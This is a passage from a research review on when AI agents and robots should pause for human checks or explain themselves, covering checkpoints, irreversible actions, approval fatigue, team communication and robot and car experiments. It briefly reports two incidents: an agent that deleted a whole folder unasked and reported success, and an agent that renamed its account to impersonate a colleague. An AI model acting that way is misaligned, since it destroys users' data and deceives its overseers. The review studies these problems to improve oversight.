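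Evidence from real failures supports checking early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of these no agent acted on it. An operator who stopped the run early might have acted on that evidence.

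### When the check misses the error

The model assumes that an agent's actions are clearly right or wrong. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants couldn't easily say whether this was an error. Checking such a choice means deciding what the user wants, which may take much longer than confirming that a file is in the right folder.

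The model also assumes that a check always finds an error if there is one, but in 5 of the 40 trials participants failed to identify the error. Three of these trials were in Overcooked, where participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

Errors that produce no warning are much harder to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking "are you sure?" at a checkpoint would probably have caught few of them. People who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those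 who missed it spent 5.8.

In the two-step example, with 80% success per step, 36% of tasks contain an error. If each check finds only 40% of errors, a single check at the end would miss 60% of them, so about 22% of all tasks would pass their first check with an error. The missed errors also make the process look faster, because nobody spends time fixing them.

A missed error can also mislead the operator later. The model treats everything before a passed checkpoint as correct, so an operator who follows it will start the next diagnosis at a point past the missed error.

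People may check less carefully after seeing good work. Participants in Dissanayake's study fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six people, but it is a worrying sign for checkpoints on an agent that is nearly always right.

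### Actions that can't be undone

Redoing a step fully corrects a mistake only if the step's effects can be reversed. Suppose the first step of the two-step task writes an invoice and the second emails it to a client. Each faulty invoice sent costs an extra 10 units in apologies and lost goodwill.

With 80% success per step and a check only at the end, every attempt, including restarts, has a 20% chance of sending out a faulty invoice. The average is 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ and so on, or 0.25 faulty invoices per task. At 10 units each, these add 2.5 units and raise the cost of checking at the end from 2.95 to 5.45. Checking after each step prevents faulty invoices from going out and still costs 3.5, so it is the better plan whenever a faulty invoice costs more than 2.2 units.

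Higher reliability raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. At 99% success per step, the middle check is worthwhile if a faulty invoice is worse than losing about 97 units of time, or about 16 minutes if a unit is 10 seconds. Many irreversible mistakes are far worse than that.

The second step can also go wrong by itself, for example if the agent emails a correct invoice to the wrong client. Checking afterwards can't prevent this, so the agent has to pause before sending the email and show the recipient as well as the invoice. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

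Actions that look reversible may not be. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a full reversal: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting already has the power to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the third condition because people may have read it. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work.

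An agent's memory may be easy to restore, but its effects on the world can remain. One agent described by Wang and colleagues had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring its memory would not have changed the account's name back. Across the study, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. The other 60 errors were not all permanent, though. In 56 runs, the agent would have repeated a faulty plan or policy, and an operator's correction could prevent that.

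### Who decides when to pause

Letting the agent decide when to pause would bring back the weakness that checkpoints are meant to avoid. In a test described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions went from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The agent deleted it all without asking and reported success.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, has a language model judge whether each action is irreversible or potentially harmful. The system requires approval before the agent submits a form, sends an email or buys something, and whenever the model's judgment is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi instead use a fixed list of tools, sorted into five classes by how far their effects can be undone, and treat any unlisted tool as irreversible. Such lists are open to dispute. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help and reached the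 same rating in only 75 cases, judging the action harder to undo in most of the others.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military AI agents, scores each action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and forces a pause when the total reaches a limit. This catches small commitments that add up but might each seem too minor for a human check. But with a limit of 3, at least two fully irreversible actions could go ahead before the first pause, so the most serious actions would still need their own checkpoints.

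### Why people wave prompts through

Pausing before every action that is hard to undo produces many prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, the rules required 1,904 approvals. At that rate, someone who gave an agent 50 such tasks a day would answer about 80 prompts a day.

People may stop reading the prompts that ask them to check an agent's work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of this in medicine. Clinicians may have too much work to process each alert, or they may grow used to seeing the same alert repeatedly. Making checks quicker would help with the first problem, but a quick prompt that always looks the same could make the second worse.

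*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. Eighty involved people who had approved all actions in advance, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

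A long record of approvals is poor evidence that an agent can be checked less often. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough on its own. In Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but approved a larger share of the actions they should have refused.

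*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and give a stronger warning or ask for a second confirmation when it can't.

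## Volunteered and requested information in teams

People who work closely together rarely stop to approve each other's every step, partly because they tell each other what they are doing and why. Researchers can count how often teammates volunteer information and how often they ask for it, so teams offer evidence on how much an agent should volunteer, and when.

### Explaining as the work unfolds

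For *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations* (1994), Johannesen, Cook and Woods observed anesthesiologists during brain surgery to find out how an AI system that diagnoses faults could work as part of a team. An anesthesiologist keeps track of blood loss, circulation, breathing and the depth of anesthesia, and the staff have to work out what is wrong while the patient's condition keeps changing.

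In *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, Woods and Patterson (2000) cite these observations as evidence that people solving a problem together tend to explain the basis for their assessments as they go, without waiting to be asked. This builds common ground, which keeps later explanations short. Suppose an anesthesiologist mentions that the patient's blood pressure began to fall after a certain drug. Ten minutes later, "still falling" is enough for colleagues who heard this, but someone who has just walked in also needs to be told about the drug and when the fall began.

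Expert systems, by contrast, typically explained themselves once, after reaching a conclusion. Woods and Patterson argue that this fails when one fault sets off others, because people then have more to monitor, more to decide and more colleagues to inform. The explanation arrived however busy they were, and it was not connected to the data they were examining. Many practitioners ignored the system. The nuclear industry had a similar experience in the early 1980s. It tried to automate fault diagnosis, but gave up after this added to its operators' data overload.

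A running commentary may take as much attention in total as requested information, but people hear much of it before the busiest moments. Johannesen and colleagues observed teams at work and did not compare talkative teams with quiet ones, so their study does not show whether running commentary makes surgery safer.

### The anticipation ratio

The anticipation ratio is the number of times team members volunteer information divided by the number of times they request it. A team that volunteers 60 pieces of information and makes 20 requests has a ratio of 3. The count of volunteered information must exclude answers to requests, or a team that answered each request once and volunteered nothing would score 1 instead of 0.

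A high ratio suggests that people know what their teammates will need and supply it before being asked. Entin and Serfaty (1999) tested whether training could produce this in five-person naval teams. The teams worked in a simulated warship control room, where they had to judge which of many ships and aircraft in the Arabian Gulf were threats. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes the procedure at one of the experiment's two sites, where Green was a participant.

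Each team played a low-stress and a high-stress scenario, went through its training, and then played another of each. Two of the six teams at Green's site were controls. Two others learned to recognize stress, help overloaded teammates and anticipate requests. The last two had the same training, and their leaders also periodically summarized the situation. After each summary, the other members only had to report information that didn't fit it.

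The training improved performance, especially under high stress, and members of the trained teams became better at anticipating each other's needs. Green analyzed the six teams and also found that the training worked, but found no conclusive effect of stress.

The experiment had a control group, so it is good evidence that the training helped. It is weaker evidence that volunteering information caused the improvement, because the teams also learned to take over work from overloaded colleagues. The leader's summary is still an attractive idea for an automated agent, because one message from the leader lets four other people say less.

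### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe an experiment in which software filled one of three roles in a simulated drone crew. The navigator planned the route and passed on speed and altitude limits for each target. The pilot flew the drone and agreed on a speed and altitude with the photographer, who took the picture and told the others whether it was good. The crew members communicated only by text chat. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets.

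Ten crews had a synthetic pilot, a program that modeled human thinking and could read and write chat messages. Another ten had an inexperienced human pilot. In the remaining ten, an experimenter played an expert pilot, following a script for passing on and requesting information at the right time.

Two experimenters sorted the crews' messages into eight kinds of behavior. Status updates, suggestions and planning ahead are forms of push, while questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests are forms of pull. The experimenters agreed well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The averages were:

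| | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates per mission | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests per mission | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |

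Demir, McNeese and Cooke found in 2017 that crews with a synthetic pilot pushed and pulled less than all-human crews. Across all the crews, pushing was more closely associated with good performance than pulling was. Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot pulled more than they pushed, but the averages don't really support this, since these crews sent far more updates than questions.

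The table also shows that the anticipation ratio can be misleading. Dividing each group's status updates by the average of its first and last counts of questions gives about 2.6 for the crews with the synthetic pilot, 1.8 for those with the inexperienced pilot and 1.7 for those with the expert. The synthetic pilot's crews have the highest ratio because they asked so few questions, while the best crews, those with the expert, have the lowest. This is only a rough version of the ratio because it leaves out other kinds of push.

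*Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), which used the same task, equates effective communication with anticipating teammates' needs, and so with pushing information instead of pulling it. The expert pilot is a good counterexample, because the script had the expert ask questions as well as volunteer information. A well-timed question can prompt a teammate who has forgotten to pass something on.

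The synthetic pilot's limited language may explain some of the silence. It couldn't handle the many ways people phrase things, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for their messages. Current language models don't have this difficulty, so a crew working with one might well talk more.

### Recovering from surprises

The researchers also gave the crews "roadblocks", such as a new target that appeared mid-mission. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for crews with the expert pilot as for crews with the inexperienced pilot, and about seven times as high as for crews with the synthetic pilot. The last two groups did not differ significantly.

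*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports that crews with the synthetic pilot did as well over whole missions as crews with an inexperienced human pilot, but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. In four missions, the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its teammates altogether because of technical problems. The researchers replaced the scores for those missions with statistical estimates, so the averages may overstate its performance.

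In a later experiment with the same task, an experimenter posed as an AI pilot. Sometimes this "AI" misunderstood a message or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture, and sometimes part of a crew member's display went blank. When the pilot failed, the best of the 22 crews increased their volunteered messages from 1.2 to 2.0 a minute and their requests from 0.8 to 1.6. The weakest crews reached only 1.5 volunteered messages and 1.4 requests a minute. The best crews' anticipation ratio fell from about 1.5 to 1.25 during these failures because their requests rose proportionally more than their volunteered messages.

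This makes sense, because a teammate who has misunderstood the situation can't be relied on to volunteer the right information. The finding is partly circular, though, because the researchers ranked the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and overcoming a failure required communication.

### Do good teams volunteer more, or does volunteering make teams good?

People who understand each other's work know what to volunteer, and they would probably perform well even if they volunteered less. Experience could therefore explain both the volunteered information and the good performance.

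Cooke and colleagues saw signs of this in an earlier experiment with 20 crews, all of which had a human pilot. Over five missions, the crews sent more status updates and scored higher. Their questions about each other's status fell from 12.5 per mission to 8.3, although the drop could be due to chance. Nobody had told the crews to volunteer more information. They had only practiced, which also improves flying and photography, so the extra updates may not explain the higher scores.

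In the same experiment, crews whose members made more suggestions to each other did worse at individual targets. Suggestions are a form of push, so these crews would score well on anticipation by a simple count. The suggestions may have distracted people, but it seems more likely that crews made more suggestions because they were already struggling.

The three kinds of pilot differed in flying as well as communication. On a separate score for flying, the expert averaged 854, the inexperienced pilots 765 and the synthetic pilot 608. Some of the expert crews' advantage must have come from better flying, but the experiment can't show how much. A fair test would need pilots that flew equally well and differed only in whether they volunteered information. Experiments with robots that offer help unasked come closer to this.

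### What talk costs

Every message takes time to write and read, and it may arrive while the recipient is doing something else. In another of Cooke and colleagues' experiments, ten crews used text chat and ten used voice. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message, and performance was better when this delay was shorter.

Teams that communicate more don't reliably perform better. Among the 20 crews with human pilots, those that sent more messages tended to score lower, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. In their meta-analysis of team communication, Marlow et al. (2018) note that earlier research had linked sharing information to better performance. But they point out that researchers often measure communication in ways that don't capture whether anyone shared anything useful.

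The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* summarizes research in which better communication was associated with better performance in teams that met face to face and in teams whose members already knew each other, but not in virtual teams or among strangers. The drone crews were strangers who communicated by chat, so their results may not apply to an operator who has worked with the same agent for a year.

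Volunteering information can also reduce the number of messages, because it takes one message instead of a request and an answer. Suppose a message takes 10 seconds to write and 3 to read. A question and its answer then take 26 seconds of the two people's combined time, while volunteering the information takes 13. Volunteering saves time overall if the recipient would otherwise have asked for more than half of what the sender volunteers.

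When the sender is an automated agent, only the operator's time matters. Typing a question and reading the answer takes the operator 13 seconds, and reading an unrequested line takes 3. Push therefore saves time if the operator would have asked about more than 23% of the lines. If the operator can ask by pressing a button, which adds only 1 second to the reading time, the threshold rises to 75%. Making it easier to ask weakens the case for push, at least for information that the operator would have thought to request. Drone four's "none on map" was valuable because the operator didn't think to request it until too late.

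### When silence is efficient

In an episode of Daniel Serfaty's podcast MINDWORKS about teamwork, the speakers discuss good teams that talked less than poor ones. Members of the good teams knew each other's roles and what their teammates already knew, so they could assess a situation and mention only the important parts. Nancy Cooke links this to Entin and Serfaty's work on implicit coordination.

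In a team whose members volunteer information, silence saves effort because it is informative. If the leader of a naval team has just summarized the situation and nobody objects, the leader can assume that nobody has seen anything that contradicts the summary. That assumption is sound only if the others are paying attention and would speak up.

Taking silence for agreement can go wrong when the teammate is a machine. In the four missions where the synthetic pilot had technical problems, its teammates sent clear, timely messages and got no response. A crew that assumed the pilot had agreed would have waited for a course change that wasn't going to happen.

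A drone console could make silence easier to interpret by showing a short summary every minute or two, such as "Five drones on planned route, drone four detouring." If the summary did not appear, the operator would know that the console had a problem.

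## Experiments on when robots and vehicles explain themselves

The drone crews' human and synthetic pilots differed in how well they flew and how much they communicated. Experiments with robots and automated cars can avoid this problem by keeping the machine's actions the same and changing only when it speaks, or whether it speaks first. Researchers call a robot "proactive" whether it explains a failure before it happens, announces an ordinary action in advance or joins a conversation uninvited. The experiments also differ in whether participants could act on what they heard.

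### A robot that checks its assumptions

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that came before a robot's failure with explanations that came after it. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, helped a worker put together kits of gearbox parts. It had to drive to a table, pick a screw out of a bin and place it in a tray at another table.

The robot followed a behavior tree, which divides a task into subgoals and each subgoal into actions such as detecting a screw. When an action fails, the tree shows the action and its subgoal, but not the cause. A robot that can't pick up a screw may be too far away from it, or something may be blocking its camera. A coworker who wants to help needs to know the cause to decide whether to move the bin or clear the view.

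LeMasurier and colleagues therefore added "assumption checkers" to the tree to test conditions that the robot's program would otherwise take for granted. In the part of the tree that detects a screw, one checker continuously checks that the camera's data are up to date. Another tests a condition before an action starts, and four test whether actions have had the expected results. If a check fails, the software can report the broken assumption before the robot attempts an action that depends on it. The researchers placed all the checkers by hand.

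They then filmed the robot failing in three ways. In one the bin was empty, in another the experimenter moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, and in the third the caddy was out of reach. Each failure had three versions, and in all of them the robot spoke without a request:

- **No explanation:** after failing, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task.
- **Late explanation:** after failing, it named the subgoal and the action that had failed, for example that it could not pick a screw because it was not able to detect one.
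- **Early explanation:** before attempting the action, it named the broken assumption and the subgoal it would not be able to achieve.

In an online experiment, 186 people each watched three videos, with a different failure and a different version in each. They rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7 and chose the cause of the failure from a list.

| | Early explanation | Late explanation | No explanation |
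|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.47 | 4.08 | 3.66 |
| Perceived intelligence | 4.55 | 4.12 | 3.57 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" | 5.52 | 4.35 | 3.76 |
| Named the right cause, bin empty | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Named the right cause, bin moved | 73% | 57% | 59% |
| Named the right cause, caddy out of reach | 81% | 39% | 33% |

When the researchers asked which version people preferred, 127 chose the early explanation, 49 the late one and 7 the bare report of failure.

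The early explanation differed from the late one in content as well as timing, because only the early one gave the cause. In the videos with the empty bin, the late message mentioned that the robot could not detect a screw, and 52% of viewers wrongly concluded that the robot had missed screws in the bin. The same words would presumably have misled them just as much earlier. In the videos with the moved bin, the late explanation did no better than no explanation.

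Content seems to have affected even the ratings of timing. The robot gave the late explanation and the bare report at the same point, yet viewers rated the timing of the late explanation significantly higher. They may have judged timing partly by how useful the message was, so the early explanation's high score may also partly reflect its content. A fourth version, in which the robot gave the cause only after failing, would have separated the effects of timing and content.

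The other major limit is that viewers only answered questions about a recording, so they could not intervene. A coworker who heard that the caddy was too far away could have pushed it closer before the robot tried to reach it. The study shows that viewers understood the failure better, but it does not show that they would have prevented it. The robot also used up some of the available time by trying to detect a screw up to three times before giving up. One viewer noticed a lag but thought it made sense for the robot to look for a solution first.

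Every video ended in failure, so viewers never heard a false warning of failure. False warnings would probably have made the early explanations less popular. Even with early explanations, average trust was only slightly above the middle of the scale, which seems about right for a robot that failed every time.

### Announcements during a game

In another experiment, reported in *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020), people played a computer game that required resources in four colors. A small robot behind them collected whichever color it was facing. Every 45 seconds, its software could switch to the color that seemed most needed, and participants could overrule it by pressing a button to choose another. They had to turn around to see what the robot was doing, while arithmetic questions kept their attention on the screen.

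Each participant played three rounds. In one, the robot switched colors silently. In another, it announced which color it was going to collect, and in the third it added that the participant was low on that color and might need a lot of it. The robot made these announcements before acting and without being asked. Of the 32 people who took part, 21 provided usable data.

Average trust was 7.1 at the start, 6.7 after the silent round, 7.5 after the short announcements, and 7.8 after those with a reason. There is fairly strong evidence that both kinds of announcement raised trust, but Zhu could not establish that adding the reason helped. Several participants found the longer announcements wordy and unnecessary.

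The announcements also seem to have replaced some of the participants' own checks. In the silent round, the 17 participants who were recorded spent 4.2% of the time turned towards the robot and turned around about 1.6 times a minute. In the round with reasons, they spent 2.5% of the time turned towards it and turned around about once a minute. A direct comparison of these two rounds supported a real difference, but the analysis of all three rounds was inconclusive. Some participants said they had checked more often in the silent round because they had no other way to find out what the robot was doing.

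In a ten-minute round, the difference in looking time is about 10 seconds. The 25-word announcement with a reason also takes about 10 seconds to speak, and participants could hear it many times. A second of listening isn't equivalent to a second of looking, because people can listen while they watch a game. Still, a short announcement would probably have been a better trade-off.

Fewer glances are fine as long as the robot does what it announces. If it announced red but was stuck facing pink, only a glance would reveal the fault, and people who relied on the announcements might notice it later than people with a silent robot. Zhu planned no such faults. Adding them would make the experiment a useful test of supervision, because participants already had other work to do and a button to correct the robot, and cameras recorded when they looked.

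### Robots that explain only on request

*Self-Explaining Social Robots* (Stange, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) presents a robot with an on-request condition, in which people could ask it what it was doing or why. The robot had simulated needs that changed over time and led it to act unprompted, for example by driving towards a person or to its charger. When asked, it first gave a short answer based on its intention or action, then a longer causal explanation if the person asked for more.

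Stange and Kopp report in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* that participants hesitated to ask a robot for explanations even though the researchers had specifically told them to. Students with the tutoring program's "why?" button knew that using it was optional, but this result suggests that telling people to ask may not be enough. Perhaps asking a robot aloud feels more awkward than clicking a button, or the participants saw nothing that puzzled them.

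The study also found that people wanted to ask about the robot's earlier behavior, but the first version could explain only its current behavior. By the time someone notices something odd and decides to ask, the robot may be doing something else. With the same limit, an operator who pressed "why?" after drone four had passed the false obstacle might learn only why it was flying straight ahead. The researchers later gave the robot a searchable memory of its past actions and the reasons for them.

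In an earlier online study, Stange and Kopp examined which robot behaviors people need explained. Ninety-seven people watched videos in which a robot did six surprising things and explained them aloud without being asked. The explanations made five of the six behaviors easier to understand. They also made three of the four behaviors that people had considered undesirable seem more desirable, but did not significantly change how desirable the others seemed.

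This suggests that robots should mainly explain behavior that people find both surprising and unwelcome, which would avoid many unnecessary explanations. But an explanation can also make unwelcome behavior more acceptable, which is worrying for someone who supervises a robot. If the behavior is a mistake, the supervisor's dislike of it is useful because it prompts them to intervene, and a good explanation might remove that urge. The study didn't test this, because its viewers had no way to intervene.

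### A robot that asks whether something is wrong

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), a robot arm used a person's reactions to detect its own errors, whereas information usually flows from the robot to the person. Cameras tracked the person's facial muscles, and a language model interpreted what they said. If more than half of a four-second period looked like a reaction to an error, and the robot had moved within the last three seconds, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" A remark such as "you missed it" could also trigger the question.

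If the person confirmed that something was wrong, the robot apologized and carried out a preprogrammed correction. If not, the system became less sensitive to facial expressions for a while. People could also report an error at any time.

The experiment compared this robot with one that waited for people to report its errors. Each version worked with 14 people, who built a bench and then packed a warehouse order. Researchers planned two robot errors in each task, such as grasping the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. All the exchanges came after the errors, and participants could have the errors corrected.

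The robot that read reactions detected errors sooner, after 9.0 seconds instead of 11.2 in the building task and after 4.8 seconds instead of 6.7 in the packing task. Stiber and colleagues measured the time from when the error occurred, as a fair test of intervention requires, to when the system first flagged a possible error, before the person had answered the question. Since the robot paused when it flagged the error, this is a reasonable measure of how soon it would stop doing harm, but not of how soon it would correct the error.

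The cameras and the language model account for only part of the improvement. People working with this robot also reported errors themselves sooner than those working with the robot that waited (9.8 seconds compared with 11.2 in the building task, and 4.0 compared with 6.7 in the packing task). In the packing task, their reports were no slower than the robot's detection of their reactions. A robot that sometimes asks how things are going may make people more willing to speak up. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong and was relieved when it detected the mistake by itself.

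Participants generally saw unnecessary questions as a sign that the robot was paying attention, and weren't much annoyed by them. But each person worked with the robot for less than an hour, and someone who has answered the same question many times in a shift may feel differently.

The method works only if the person reacts to the error. A jar of nuts among office supplies looks wrong to anyone watching, but drone four's turn looked normal. A camera pointed at its operator would have recorded no surprise, so nothing would have prompted the drone to ask.

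### Robots that help without being asked

Other recent experiments compare robots that volunteer help with robots that wait for a request, but they concern help with a task more than explanations of the robot's own behavior.

Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people build seven-layer towers of colored toy bricks from memory. One brick for each layer lay out of reach across the table. Each person built one tower alone, one with a robot that fetched bricks or named the next color when asked, and one with a robot that fetched bricks unprompted and signaled errors. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so its performance did not depend on how well its software understood people.

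Of the 18 participants, twelve preferred the robot that volunteered help, five preferred the one that waited to be asked, and one preferred to work alone. Yet people finished fastest when they worked alone, because working with either robot meant waiting for it to move. The two robots did not differ significantly in speed. People seem to have accepted the delay in return for less effort.

In this experiment, the participants made the mistakes, not the robot. With the robot that waited to be asked, they made 10 errors but thought they had made 6, and only half of them ever asked for the next color. Someone who puts down a red brick instead of a blue one, and is sure it is right, has no reason to ask. The robot that volunteered help could signal such an error, and did so in 22% of the sessions.

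According to Arreghini and colleagues, a 2017 experiment by Baraglia and colleagues found that people collaborated best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but most preferred to control when it helped. Arreghini and colleagues attribute the different preferences in their own experiment partly to the harder task. Their experiment had only 18 participants, so it doesn't settle what people prefer. The five who favored the waiting robot also gave control as their reason.

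Speaking up unasked looked less helpful in an escape room. In *When May I Help You?* by Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), 28 pairs of people had up to an hour to solve four puzzles with a humanoid robot that ran on a language model. For half the pairs, the robot replied only when someone said its name. For the other half, it treated everything anyone said as addressed to it, and after 90 seconds of silence it asked how they were getting on and whether it could help. Even the robot that waited for its name passed on scheduled hints without being asked.

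Pairs with the talkative robot had about 98 interactions with it on average, compared with 29 for pairs with the waiting robot. Ten of the 14 pairs with the talkative robot solved all the puzzles, compared with 13 of the 14 with the waiting one.

Vitry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.077 for this difference, just short of significance. That value matches a test that counts the 56 people separately, even though partners always succeeded or failed together. The same test on the 28 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.33, so chance could easily explain the difference.

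People with experience of language models solved the second puzzle in under 10 minutes with the waiting robot but took about 15 with the talkative one. Vitry and colleagues suggest that these people knew how to phrase a good request, and that the talkative robot disrupted their requests by responding to remarks meant for the other person. People without experience of robots rated the talkative robot as more competent and felt more comfortable with it. These comparisons split a small sample in many ways, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

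A robot can also communicate without speaking. In *Visual Proactivity* by Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), 30 people walked towards one of four places to hand an object to a robot. When another place would have been more convenient, the robot began to move towards that place to suggest a change of plan. In 54% of the relevant trials, people changed course without the robot speaking. In another 30% the robot gave way, and in the remaining 16% it slowed down and asked.

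The movement came before the handover, and people could ignore it. One participant first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then realized it was guiding them. The participant was right, but someone supervising a faulty robot could wrongly draw the same conclusion if its movement looked intentional, as drone four's turn to the east did.

### Cars that explain before or after they act

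Drivers have much less time than someone building a tower. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages with 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometer course themselves, but the car braked automatically when an obstacle such as debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

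Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, more than any other group. Those who also heard why did so 1.1 times. Hearing the reason alone made no difference compared with silence. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive and steered less carefully. Of the six driving measures, which included collisions, only running over the road edge showed a significant effect, so the finding needs repeating.

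Drivers accepted the car more readily when the message included the reason for its action. The message that gave both the action and the reason went with the safest driving, but it also caused the most negative feelings. Koo and colleagues think it gave drivers too much to process at once. That message, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", takes more than two seconds to speak, so the car would have started braking before the message ended.

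The messages came unprompted and before the action, and the drivers had a steering wheel and pedals. But the automatic braking was always appropriate, so the drivers had no reason to override it. A second's notice would hardly have been enough time to do so anyway, since a car travels 29 meters in a second at 65 mph, the simulated highway's speed limit.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) allowed more time and directly compared explanations given before an action with those given after it. Thirty-two people each took four simulated rides of 6 to 8 minutes in a car that did all the driving. On each ride, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or stopping for a police vehicle. It explained them 7 seconds in advance, explained them within a second afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained in advance and then asked for permission.

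Participants trusted the car significantly more when it explained itself in advance than when it explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). Averaged together, the two kinds of explanation did not raise trust, which suggests that the explanations afterwards achieved little. Neither anxiety nor workload differed significantly between the rides, although workload was lowest with explanations in advance. It averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so explanations had little room to reduce it.

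This is a better test of timing than the gearbox robot experiment, because both the early and the late explanations gave the action and its cause. However, the events differed between the kinds of ride. For example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle on the ride with explanations in advance, and changed lanes around a stopped truck on the ride with explanations afterwards. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have come from the events.

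Participants could influence the car only on the ride with permission, where they could stop an action by refusing it. They gave this car lower trust ratings than the car that explained its actions in advance and went ahead without asking permission (p = 0.04), and they also thought it less intelligent. When they ranked the four rides by trust, however, these two ranked about equally, and both ranked above the ride with explanations afterwards.

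Asking for permission had no practical benefit here, because every action was reasonable and a refusal could only have made things worse. If one action in ten had been a mistake, participants might have valued the request more. The results show that people dislike being asked for permission by a car that is always right, but not how many bad decisions they would have stopped if the car had made mistakes.

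Du and colleagues argue that timing explains why earlier studies disagreed. Teams led by Koo and Forster had found benefits from explanations given before an action. In 2018, Körber and colleagues found that explaining a takeover request afterwards did not significantly increase trust, though people felt they understood the reasons better. Du's explanation is plausible, but Körber's participants also had to take control of the car, which differs from watching it change lanes, so this one contrasting study can't show that timing made the difference.

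*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) evaluated explanations for passengers on real roads. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarizes that study as finding that passengers preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to information presented continuously. It also cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which people favored explanations when a crash seemed close or an emergency arose. Kim's participants had no driving task, so their preferences don't show what would help someone take over.

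A car could therefore use traffic risk to decide when to explain itself. In the rule p × B > C, risk helps estimate B, the loss that a notice could avoid, but not p, the probability that the machine needs help. A rule based on risk would make a car explain how it is passing a cyclist even if it is doing so perfectly, but would not make drone four explain its turn, because an empty sky looks safe. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car agent should talk, lists other factors that affected how people judged explanations in previous research, including whether the explanations were correct, how difficult the driving was and people's cultural background.

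### Chances to intervene

An experiment can show whether an explanation helped someone to stop or correct a machine in time only if the machine makes mistakes and participants can do something about them. Few of these experiments met both conditions:

| Experiment | Who started the exchange | When | Did the researchers plan failures or mistakes by the machine? | What participants could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
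| LeMasurier and colleagues | Robot | Before or after a failure | Yes | Watch recordings |
| Zhu | Robot | Before it changed color | No | Choose another color |
| Stiber and colleagues | Robot or person | After an error | Yes | Have the error corrected |
| Arreghini and colleagues | Robot or person | During the task | No | Build the tower and ask for help |
| Vitry and colleagues | Robot or person | During the task | No | Solve puzzles and ask for help |
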